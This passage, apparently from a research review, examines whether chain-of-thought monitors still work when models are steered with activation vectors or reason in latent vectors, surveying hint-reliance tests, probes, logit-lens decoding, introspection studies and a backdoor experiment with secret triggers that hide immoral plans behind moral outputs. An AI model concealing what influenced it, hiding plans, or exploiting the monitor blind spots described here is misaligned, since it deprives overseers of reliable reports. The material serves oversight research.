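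GPT-6 Astra has weakened that reassurance. Its controllability score was 60.9 percent, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. Astra is also less monitorable than Sol. Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the drop, because Astra scored lower at most output lengths, according to the system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

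Low scores on such tests may also understate what a model can do. Van Deventer and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the first few tokens. Some thinking models almost always begin with the same word, such as "Okay", which immediately breaks many formatting rules. When the researchers supplied even one compliant opening token, the models followed instructions about style or added content much more often. This helped less with instructions to leave something out. Across twelve models, skill at leaving things out was sometimes correlated with lower monitorability, while skill at adding or restyling text was mostly correlated with higher monitorability. The sample is small, and none of the tests involved a model trying to evade a monitor.

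The method from He and colleagues steers that first token. A vector that makes a thinking model skip its usual opening might also give the model more control over the reasoning that follows. This is a guess, but if it is right, a controllability score measured without steering may not apply once the vector is on.

### Reasoning the model needs

The steps a model needs are the hardest for it to leave out of its written reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested how much this helps a monitor. They gave seven thinking models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark that pushed against the model's usual choice. One such remark was that an airline's parent company had withheld wages. Although the monitor knew which remark to look for, it found signs of the remark's influence in the reasoning in only 12 percent of the cases where the remark changed the choice.

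The researchers then split the fact into a chain. One company operates the airline, a second handles its baggage, a third supplies the second's staff, and so on, until the last link reveals the withheld wages. They scattered the links through the prompt and made the chain long enough that models could connect the links only with written reasoning. Six links were enough for most models, but two of the Claude models needed 15. Detection rose to 51 percent when the fact was split this way.

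Written reasoning is therefore much more informative when the model needs it to complete the task, but the monitor still missed half the cases. This may be because, as in Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis task, the model needs to write out the links but doesn't need to state that they decided its choice.

Written reasoning can be just as useful to a monitor when the model doesn't need it. In another of their tests, a remark about a software library, such as a complaint about how its maintainers treat volunteers, led models to choose a different library. The monitor caught 93 percent of these switches, although a model could probably act on such a remark without writing about it. In a separate run with an earlier version of the monitor, detection stayed at 86 percent when a system prompt encouraged brevity.

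Steering that shortens a solution without reducing accuracy must keep most of the steps the model needs, so it mainly removes other text. A monitor that relies on remarks the model volunteers, like the one in the software test, is therefore more likely to lose information under steering than one that relies on the necessary steps. The brevity result makes this conclusion less certain, since models asked to be brief may still mention what influenced them.

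### Monitors on steered and unsteered runs

No published study seems to have run a monitor on both steered and unsteered answers to the same questions when the steering vector is meant to replace a reasoning prompt. Two studies make this comparison with vectors built for other purposes.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland steered Qwen3-8B on the software test with six vectors meant to make its reasoning less open. Without steering, the monitor detected the remark's influence in 18 of 20 switches. With a vector for rationalising decisions in technical terms, it did so in 12 of 19. Detection rates with the other five vectors ranged from 69 to 100 percent. A drop as large as the one to 12 of 19 would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, and testing six vectors makes a chance result more likely. The drop did not appear on the everyday choices, where detection was 34 percent without steering and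 38 percent with the same vector.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered models in the opposite direction, toward mentioning a cue in their written reasoning. Their clearest result came from Gemma-3-12B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the share of traces that mentioned the cue rose from 62 to 89 percent. The model gave the cued answer about as often as before, but the share of those answers whose traces didn't mention the cue fell from 31 to 5 percent. On a smaller Gemma model, the same approach had almost no effect.

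A vector can therefore make a trace more informative as well as less. A developer might be able to combine a vector that triggers short reasoning with one that makes the model mention its influences, but neither study tried this.

### Five uses of the text

An overseer uses written reasoning for several purposes, and some need more of it than others. The judgments in this table are inferences from the results above.

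| Purpose | With a short trace | With only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a wrong step | Only if the step is still written | Requires redoing the work |
| Seeing a plan before the action | Often possible | Not possible |
| Seeing which input the model relied on | Open influences yes, subtle ones much less | Requires rerunning with the input changed |
| Stopping a run early | Possible between actions | Only after the first visible action |
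| Reconstructing an incident | Partial | Actions and follow-up questions only |

Finding a wrong step depends most on full text, because the overseer has to work out again every step that steering removes.

Shortening the reasoning is less likely to remove a plan, because a plan can be stated in a few words. "Let's hack" is enough to alert a monitor, and so is a remark that the chart is missing. The plan only has to appear in the trace before the model acts. A model that answers in one token has no room to write a plan or remark first.

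The advice and medical tests show that an overseer can see the model's reliance on some inputs but not others. Even reasoning that correctly names an input can mislead, because it may not show how consistently the model uses it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how much a model's reasoning on one case helped other models predict its answers to similar cases. This benefit fell in 11 of 15 settings after training for brevity, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. Before training, the Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and for only 1 percent of the others. After training with one of the length targets, it predicted diabetes in 91 percent of samples for the diabetic group and in about a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor. An overseer who read one trace would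 see nothing wrong and would have to ask the same question several times to discover the problem. Steering could have the same effect, so a test of a steered model needs repeated samples.

To stop a run early, a monitor that works alongside the model has to interrupt it in time. At 50 tokens a second, a trace of 268 tokens gives the monitor about five seconds before the answer, and a trace of 53 tokens gives it about one. This timing hardly matters if the software holds every action until the monitor has approved it.

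Investigators reconstructing an incident want to know what the model considered and rejected as well as what it did, and steering for brevity tends to remove the rejected alternatives from its written reasoning. They can recover some of this by questioning the model afterwards. OpenAI kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in context and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way. This improved monitorability, especially for runs at low reasoning effort, and most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying. The results are preliminary, and a steered run leaves the model less earlier reasoning to draw on. Investigators would also have to choose whether to keep the steering vector on during questioning. Keeping it on may shorten the new reasoning too, while turning it off means questioning the model in a different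 state from the one in which it acted.

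## Monitoring models trained to reason without words

Almost nobody has run a monitor on a steered model that answers without written reasoning. Researchers have run monitors on latent-reasoning models, which learn to pass vectors from one step to the next and write only the answer. These models are the closest tested case of an overseer losing access to written reasoning. Davies and Bearman say monitoring depends on a chain of five conditions. The first is that written reasoning exists and that complex tasks need it, and they list latent reasoning as the threat to this condition.

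### How a model learns to reason in vectors

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe COCONUT (from "Chain of Continuous Thought"), a method that feeds the model's final activation back in as its next input, in place of a written token. The model repeats this a fixed number of times after reading the question and then writes its answer. These repeated passes make the opaque serial depth of latent reasoning so large.

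Training starts from written solutions and removes their steps one at a time. For the baker problem, the model would first learn to write every step. In the next stage, a vector or two would replace "6 × 12 = 72", and the model would write the rest. Later stages would replace the subtraction and the division. Training penalises errors only in the remaining text, so the first vector has to help the model predict that text but doesn't have to encode 72.

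Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one model in two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Training minimises

α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(match)

where the first two terms penalise wrong text. The third is the average difference, across all layers, between the teacher's and the student's activations at the colon in "The answer is:". This matching term does much of the work. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 24.5 percent for a version built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

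The reason for matching activations at the colon is close to the idea behind steering. Shen and colleagues argue that written steps affect that activation roughly by addition:

h with written steps ≈ h without them + a shift

The derivation leaves out part of the attention calculation, so the equation is only an approximation. It has the same form as h + αv, but the shift depends on the problem. A fixed steering vector adds the same values whether the baker has 27 rolls left or 270, so it can't supply the subtotal.

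Neither method controls what each vector holds, and Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that this can make training collapse. When they gave COCONUT five vectors, accuracy dropped to 12.5 percent. The vectors had become nearly identical and held mostly numbers, with almost no trace of operators such as plus and minus. Their remedy is a decoder, a second language model that has to write out step k of the solution from vector k alone. Its errors count towards the training loss:

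λ₁·L(steps) + λ₂·L(answer)

This raised COCONUT's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6 to 44.8 percent. The model doesn't need the decoder at run time, but an overseer could keep it to translate the vectors back into text.

Latent reasoning recovers most of the benefit of written steps on easy problems. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B scored 30.9 percent when trained to answer directly, 55.6 percent when trained with CODI, a latent reasoning method, and 61.6 percent when trained to write its steps.

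### A hint test with and without written steps

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares monitors on four versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answers directly, one writes its steps, and the other two use CODI and SIM-CoT. The tasks are GSM8K and the multiple-choice commonsense questions in ECQA.

The model answered each question with and without a hint, in which the user mentions what they think the answer is. A case counts as hint-reliant only if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The monitor sees only the run with the hint, so it has to infer what the model would have answered without it.

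The hinted answer was always correct. Models rarely reach a randomly chosen wrong answer on their own, so if the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have detected reliance on them just by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

There were four kinds of monitor:

- An exact-match rule flags every answer that equals the hint.
- A prompted language model, Qwen3-14B, reads the written steps and judges whether the hint steered the answer.
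- A fine-tuned language model learns from labelled examples to classify the text.
- A probe learns from the same labels to classify the activations at the answer.

The models needed extra training before they relied on hints enough for that reliance to be studied. On mathematics, the published CODI model did worse when the prompt contained the right answer, scoring 30.7 percent instead of 55.5 percent. After fine-tuning on prompts with hints, it scored 94.5 percent with the hint and 54.4 percent without. Ferreira and colleagues averaged their results over versions saved throughout this training, which rely on the hint to different degrees.

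The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random case where the model relied on a hint above a random case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitors were not trained on SVAMP (mathematics) or SIQA (questions about social situations). The GSM8K and ECQA scores were calculated by subtracting the reported change from the score on the new dataset, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

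| Model | Monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Direct answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Vectors as tokens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
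| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Vectors as tokens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder's text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Every text monitor in the table is fine-tuned and is given the question and hint as well as the output. Including the written steps, rather than the answer alone, gives these monitors a clear advantage on mathematics but none on the commonsense questions.

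Using correct hints creates a problem for all these scores. A model that nearly always follows the hint counts as hint-reliant whenever it would otherwise have been wrong. A monitor can therefore do well by judging how hard the question is for the model, without detecting anything about the hint. This may explain why monitors that saw only the question and the answer reached 0.81 for the latent models on mathematics.

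### When the steps contradict the answer

In one mathematics example, the model's last written step is 16 / 20 × 100 = 80, but it answers 60. The last step contradicted the answer in 79 percent of hint-reliant cases and 4 percent of the others. For commonsense questions, Ferreira and colleagues found that the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option in 26 percent of hint-reliant cases and 7 percent of the others.

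If 20 of 100 mathematics answers depend on the hint, someone who flagged every contradiction would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag about 3 of the other 80. With the same split on the commonsense questions, they would catch about 5 and wrongly flag about 6.

In mathematics, the written steps reveal the hint's influence because the model works out its own result and then gives the hinted one. The influence is harder to detect in commonsense questions, since a model can write a plausible argument for almost any option. Some responses still contradict themselves. One explains that people usually use a comforter in the bedroom and then chooses "living room".

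To check that the monitor was detecting contradictions, Ferreira and colleagues took the commonsense cases that relied on the hint and replaced the reasoning with reasoning from another, randomly chosen question. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The maths result may not hold for models that are better at hiding their use of a hint. A model that adjusted its arithmetic until it reached the hinted number would leave no contradiction at the end, so a monitor would have to find the false step instead.

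### Turning vectors back into text

The "vectors as tokens" rows use the logit lens, which applies the model's usual last step, the conversion to token probabilities, to an activation that the model doesn't turn into a token:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation, W holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Ferreira and colleagues gave the monitor the ten most likely tokens for each latent vector.

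On mathematics, this closed most of the gap between the latent models and the model that writes out its steps. The lens often recovered numbers from the calculation, so a monitor could compare them with the answer much as it would with written steps.

SIM-CoT's decoder, which was meant to be easier to read, barely improved on seeing the answer alone. In one problem, James delivers 600 newspapers, 198 to one district and 209 to another, and the question asks how many go to the third. The decoder's output began with 1980 − 198 = 1710 and 198 + 100 = 278. Both equations are wrong, and neither is part of the problem. The decoder produces only one equation per vector, while the lens gives ten candidates, which may include the right number among irrelevant ones. That could be why the lens worked better despite being cruder, although the study doesn't test this.

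For commonsense questions, both methods produced almost nothing useful. For a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the decoder repeated a sentence about people taking a vacation in a house. On CODI, the lens's most common tokens were words such as "typically" and "especially".

The lens also lost most of its advantage on new mathematics problems. On SVAMP, monitors that used it scored only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than monitors given just the answer, while the monitor with written steps still reached 0.89. For SIM-CoT, the most frequent tokens had been digits and operators on GSM8K, but on SVAMP they were "answer" and its variants, which contain no information about the calculation.

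The probes held up on SVAMP, but on SIQA the SIM-CoT probe's score fell by 0.25, to 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. The CODI probe's score fell by 0.17, to 0.74, while the probe for the model that answers directly lost only 0.06. An overseer who tested the probes only on ECQA would have greatly overestimated how well the SIM-CoT and CODI probes work on SIQA.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, a 2023 paper on an improved version of the lens, had already found that the original fails on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the original seems to work, a model may represent the same information differently from layer to layer. COCONUT and CODI avoid some of this difficulty because their latent vectors come from the final layer, whose output the conversion to tokens was trained on.

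### What the vectors contain

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, searched the vectors for whole solutions. They worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared earlier. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lens shows the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and then the answer, 70, among the likely tokens of successive vectors.

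Across the four models tested on GSM8K problems, the search found a known correct solution for 65 to 93 percent of right answers and 24 to 36 percent of wrong ones. A control search for solutions to other problems found one in 2 to 8 percent of cases, even with five tries. The search could take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. When it could use only numbers from the vectors, it found complete solutions for only 8 to 17 percent of right answers in three of the four models. Those vectors mostly hold results, so the reader has to work out where each result came from.

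An overseer usually doesn't have a correct solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also built candidate steps from the decoded numbers and tested each step by changing the question. If a vector holds 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 4 in the question should change the decoded number from 30 to 40. With COCONUT on GPT-2, they could assemble a full solution for 93 percent of right answers if each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67 percent if it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. Moving COCONUT to the larger Llama-3.2-1B lowered the rate by as much as 49 points.

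The method therefore gives an overseer the least to read when the model is wrong. A missing solution signals that an error is more likely, but it doesn't show where the error is.

A readable number might still not affect the answer. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments that replace one latent vector with another, which show that CODI's vectors can store intermediate results. In three-step problems, the third and fifth of six vectors hold the two subtotals. Replacing one of these with a vector from an unrelated problem leaves accuracy unchanged if the subtotal is the same. If the subtotal is different, the answer often changes to match, although in most cases it still follows the original question.

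On some tasks, the latent vectors hardly affect the model's answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that on two sets of logic puzzles, models almost always gave the same answer without latent vectors as with them. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that CODI still solved about 30 percent of GSM8K problems without any vectors, the same as a model trained to answer directly. They also added overwhelming noise to the last reasoning step before the answer. Accuracy with written reasoning fell almost to zero, while COCONUT's accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B fell only from about 34 to 20 percent.

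Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that if the vectors also do little on commonsense questions, that would help explain why monitors found so little in them. The vectors would contain no reasoning to recover, and the hint's influence would lie elsewhere.

One vector may also hold several possible next steps. Hao and colleagues argued that COCONUT uses this to explore many paths at once, ruling out bad ones as it goes. Cui and colleagues confirmed that a vector can encode several candidates but found that the models drop many of them too early for this to count as a real search. Either way, an overseer who reads only the most likely token may miss other steps that the vector encodes.

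### Hidden intentions in a latent model

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tested a more worrying behaviour than following a hint. He trained a GPT-2 model with COCONUT on 10,000 everyday moral situations and gave it two secret trigger tokens. The first was meant to switch the latent reasoning to immoral plans while the output stayed moral. The second, which had no effect alone, let those plans reach the output. The model gave moral answers 91.7 percent of the time with only the first trigger, and immoral answers 87.6 percent of the time with both.

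Ramjee trained probes to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the second. He then tested whether they could distinguish runs with only the first trigger from runs with neither, where the outputs look alike. The probes were right 89.4 percent of the time at the first latent vector but only 58.3 percent at the sixth. He concludes that the model plans early and suppresses the plan later, so monitors should read the early vectors.

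In both comparisons, however, only one side has the first trigger in its prompt. A probe that detected only that token would do well on both, and its accuracy might also fade as the model moved towards an ordinary answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probe detects the state the trigger causes or the trigger itself. Adding a third token that appeared equally often in training but had no effect on behaviour would make the test stronger.

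### What carries over to steering

The contradiction check in mathematics needs very little text, because it compares only the last step with the answer. It would still work on a steered Llama that writes a few short equations, but not on one that writes only the answer. The last step must also come from the model's own reasoning, because a trace that merely restates the hinted answer would pass the check.

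In Ferreira and colleagues' study, the model trained to answer directly is probably the best comparison for a steered model that gives only an answer. Both are ordinary transformers that don't pass along latent vectors. The direct-answer model's probe was among the best on every dataset, so activations can still contain signs of a hint when there is no reasoning text. But steering changes the activations, and the study didn't test a probe on steered activations.

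Written steps also let a monitor detect hint-reliance without training examples, an advantage the table doesn't show. Qwen3-14B scored 0.88 on GSM8K by reading the steps, and it needed only the hint and a description of what to look for. Apart from the exact-match rule, every monitor that worked without written steps had learned from labelled cases, which the researchers made by running each question twice. An overseer who loses the text would need to collect such examples for every behaviour of interest, including those nobody has anticipated.

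Decoding is much less likely to carry over to steered models. CODI and SIM-CoT learn from written solutions and put their intermediate results in a few known positions, so researchers know where to look and can expect to find something like words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning without such examples. A steered model isn't trained to store its intermediate results in any particular place. If it computes 72 and 27 on the way to 9, those values could appear at any layer, over any token of the question, and perhaps in a form the lens can't read.

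Activation steering can also be combined with latent reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports that the early latent vectors have the most influence on the answer, and that adjusting them at run time raises accuracy without further training. A developer who did this would be steering a model that already writes no reasoning, and altering the vectors an overseer might try to decode.

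All of these results come from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and researchers had trained the behaviours into them. Fine-tuning a model to copy hints may leave a cleaner signal in its activations than a habit it picked up by itself. Hints are also unusually easy to monitor because each is a single sentence in the prompt. An overseer can remove it, run the question again and compare the answers, which isn't possible with a plan the model formed by itself.

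## Whether a steered model's text reveals the steering

Unlike a hint, a steering vector appears in neither the prompt nor the transcript. When a steered model solves the baker problem by writing "72 − 45 = 27, and 27 / 3 = 9", its answer looks just like that of a terse unsteered model. An overseer with just the text can detect the steering only if it visibly affects the writing or the model can report it when asked.

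### Instructions and passing remarks

Duzan and Cooper Stickland added the remarks about airlines and software libraries to prompts as part of a benchmark that presents each influence in two forms. In the implicit form, the user mentions a detail in passing. In the explicit form, the user tells the model to act on the same detail and hide that it did. The task and the detail stay the same, so a difference in detection must come from how the user delivers the detail.

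The benchmark's remaining tasks are of two kinds. In one, models rate essays, job candidates, patients or creative writing from 1 to 10, and the prompt includes something irrelevant, such as a patient's comment that Mercury is in retrograde. In the other, models answer very hard exam questions after seeing worked examples whose correct answers are all in the same position. The table shows how often, in percent, the monitor detected the influence when it had changed the result. The last column shows results with an added system prompt that a developer might write to keep models focused on relevant facts.

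| Task | Explicit instruction | Passing detail | Passing detail with focusing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62 | 16 | 5 |
| Ratings | 68 | 57 | 25 |
| Exam questions | 60 | about 19 | Not tested |
| Software libraries | 94 | 93 | 57 |

Detection was 41 to 46 points lower for passing details in two of the four settings. (The 19 percent for exam questions follows from the reported gap of 41 points. Grok 3 Mini noticed the pattern aloud in 75 percent of cases, and the other six models averaged 5.)

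Models told to hide an instruction often revealed it by writing about how to follow it. A steering vector supplies no instruction to write about, so it is more like the passing detail. It may be even harder to detect, because the model can't quote a vector as it can a detail in the prompt. The monitor in these tests also knew exactly which detail to look for. Together, these conditions may explain why detection was so high for software libraries, where models readily discussed the remark.

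Detection on everyday choices rose from 12 to 51 percent when models needed to reason in writing. The gain was largest for Claude Opus 4.5, from 6 to 76 percent, while detection barely changed for Grok 3 Mini. This effect is also unlikely to help detect steering with a vector, because the vector acts on the activations directly and the model has nothing to work out first.

On everyday choices, the focusing prompt barely reduced how often the remark changed the model's decision, but the reasoning stopped showing the remark's influence. A developer who added the prompt to make the model fairer, and tested only whether its reasoning sounded fairer, would have counted this as an improvement.

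### The steering test on Qwen3-8B

The six vectors that Duzan and Cooper Stickland tried on Qwen3-8B targeted style and disclosure. None was meant to raise accuracy or replace a reasoning prompt, so the results provide little evidence about vectors built for either purpose.

The judge looked for the influence of the remark in the prompt, as in the rest of the benchmark. The test therefore measured whether steering makes a model less open about something it has read, not whether the text reveals the steering.

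Disclosure fell from 90 to 63 percent with the most effective vector, or from 18 of 20 switches to 12 of 19. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the vector had no effect. Across both conditions the judge missed 9 of 39 switches. If those misses fell at random, the chance that exactly k of them were among the 20 unsteered switches would be

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(19, 9 − k) / C(39, 9)

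where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The observed split has k = 2, with a probability of 0.045. The two-sided test adds every split that is no more likely, which here means k = 0, 1, 8 and 9:

0.0004 + 0.0071 + 0.0452 + 0.0113 + 0.0008 ≈ 0.065

That p-value applies to one vector chosen in advance. With six independent tests, the chance that at least one would give a p-value this low is up to 1 − 0.935⁶, or about a third. The tests weren't independent, since all six vectors shared one set of unsteered runs, and the 44 runs per condition reused four coding tasks. Even so, a result this size is not unusual for the best of six vectors.

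A follow-up gives another reason for doubt. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland combined the same vector with system prompts meant to play down non-technical remarks, disclosure rose to between 92 and 100 percent (57 of 60 switches in total). The prompts may have drawn the model's attention to the remark and cancelled the vector's effect, but a simpler explanation is that 12 of 19 was partly due to chance. The effect also did not appear on everyday choices, and on the exam questions the unsteered rate was already only 5 percent, too low to show a drop.

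Whether steering changes disclosure also depends on how one measures it. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, 2026) found that steering changed how often models explicitly mentioned hidden instructions, but a monitor reading the reasoning flagged about as many runs as it did without steering.

### Steering towards acknowledgement

When Nguyen and colleagues steered in the opposite direction, their best result was a rise from 62 to 89 percent in the share of traces that mentioned a cue. That result came from one model on one exam, and the cue was an appeal to a Stanford professor's opinion. With the same cue, Gemma-3-12B gained 10 points on the BBH puzzles and 6 on GPQA. Qwen-3.5-9B gained slightly on GPQA and nothing elsewhere.

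In settings where steering worked, it hardly mattered how the vector had been made. Nguyen and colleagues built vectors from four cues (the professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about the grader and an improper insider tip) and tested every vector on every cue. The gain from a vector borrowed from another cue had a correlation of 0.87 with the gain from the test cue's own vector, but only 0.11 with the borrowed vector's gain on its original cue. The 0.87 is inflated because the two gains share test questions and unsteered runs. Using separate halves of the questions lowered the correlation to about 0.41, though the smaller samples also make it noisier. A developer would still have to test a borrowed vector on the intended model and task, because its success elsewhere predicts little.

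The average gains combine changes in both directions. On GPQA with the professor cue, steering Gemma-3-12B added a mention of the cue to 22 percent of traces and removed it from 16 percent. Steering also raised the share of incoherent traces by 2 to 3 points on average, and accuracy fell by up to 7 points.

A mention of a cue doesn't prove that the model used it. In the successful MMLU test, 89 percent of steered traces mentioned the professor, but only 35 percent ended in the professor's answer, so at least 54 percent mentioned the professor but gave another answer. In some of these traces, the model may have weighed the professor's opinion and rejected it, which a monitor would want to know. In others, it may have mentioned the professor only because of the steering vector. Nguyen and colleagues count any mention as faithful but acknowledge that a mention may not reflect the computation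 behind the answer.

These vectors also make a model's text disclose more about the prompt, but not about the steering. If a developer added a second vector to raise accuracy, the text might mention every hint in the question but neither vector.

### Influences that never reach the answer

An overseer who sees only the answer misses much of what the reasoning reveals. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 exam questions with misleading hints. In the 10,506 responses where the model chose the hinted wrong answer, he searched the reasoning and the answer text separately for words related to the hint.

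| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The hint appears in the reasoning or the answer in 88 percent of cases, but in the answer in only 33 percent. If a steering vector removed the separate reasoning and left the answers unchanged, an overseer would miss the hint in the 55.4 percent of cases where it appears only in the reasoning. A steered Llama that writes a few lines of working in its answer might mention the hint there more often, since it has no separate reasoning in which to mention it instead.

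Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. Qwen3.5-27B did this in 19.6 percent of cases and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7 percent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint-related word. The kind of hint also mattered. Models that followed a professor's suggestion mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 59 percent of the time. When the hint was unauthorised information, they mentioned it only in the reasoning 63 percent of the time.

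Keyword matching probably overstates how often the reasoning discloses the hint's influence. Keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can turn up in ordinary reasoning, especially in a trace of several thousand tokens. Nearly 98 percent of the responses that followed the professor contained a keyword such as "expert" somewhere. In Young's companion study, a language model that judged the full reasoning for the same kind of hint rated only 53.9 percent faithful. The 11.8 percent with no mention in either place could therefore underestimate silent influence, although some responses may have reached the hinted answer without using the hint.

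### Signs of steering in the writing

Steering sometimes damages the text in ways that a reader can notice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) classifies the reasoning that models wrote when steered towards wrong answers. It reports made-up support for the steered answer and conclusions that didn't follow from the steps, with more hallucination under stronger steering. However, unsteered models make these mistakes too.

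Self-correction may be a more specific sign of steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that break off and correct themselves while researchers steer them with SAE features. Without steering, the models never corrected themselves in about 2,500 trials each, so self-correction is good evidence of steering on those prompts. It would be much weaker evidence in a thinking model, which routinely writes "Wait" and starts again.

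A vector can also change what a model writes about its situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering can make models say more often that they may be in a test, though the size of the increase varies between models. An overseer who read such a comment would see the vector's effect but probably attribute it to the prompt.

These signs come from steering that pulls a model away from its task or makes it write about a chosen subject. A developer who wants accuracy will pick a vector and a strength that keep the answers correct and the prose fluent. Better vectors leave fewer mistakes for a reader to notice or for the model to correct.

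### Asking an untrained model

An auditor could ask the model whether someone has altered its activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's Claude models could sometimes detect an injected concept, with no false alarms in 100 trials of production models. Later studies of open models have produced conflicting results on how far this ability goes.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. He compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which he asked the same question without altering anything. In the largest set of tests, with 11,216 pairs of runs on two models, the answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. The data rule out an advantage over guessing of more than about 0.0015.

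Probes could easily detect the alteration from the models' activations. A probe at the layer where the change occurred was right 95.8 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75 percent for Mistral-7B, and probes at the deeper layers tested made no errors on 48 test cases. The information therefore survives almost to the point where the model generates text, but the text doesn't report it. On essentially every run, Qwen's answer was that nothing had changed, but its confidence was lower when something had. That confidence weakly separated the two kinds of run, with an AUROC of 0.647.

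*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Open models detected injected concept vectors at moderate rates with no false positives, and removing the activation directions linked to refusal raised detection by 53 percent. The two studies' results may differ because a vector for a concept such as "London" gives the model a subject to notice, whereas Ferrara's main tests rescaled activations that had no such subject. A vector that starts written reasoning has no obvious subject either, so Ferrara's result may apply better to it.

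A steered model that correctly answers "yes" when asked about an injected thought may not have detected it, because the vector might push the model towards agreeing with whatever it is asked. Comparison with unsteered runs can't expose this, because the model says no without the vector. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) therefore added a control question under the same steering, and found that the whole apparent ability in its tests came from a general shift towards "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues that a simple link between steering and "yes" doesn't explain its own results, so the shift may account for only some models' reports.

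Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested another explanation, that models notice anything unusual, not steering in particular. In one condition, they left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had seemed able to tell steered runs from normal ones, but they often labelled these prompts as steering too. With "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. An auditor who relied on such reports could mistake an odd system prompt for a steering vector.

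### Training a model to notice

Training considerably changes how well models detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a vector had been added and to name its concept. The training covered 500 concepts and included runs with no vector, runs with random noise, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The table gives percentages of steered runs.

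| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

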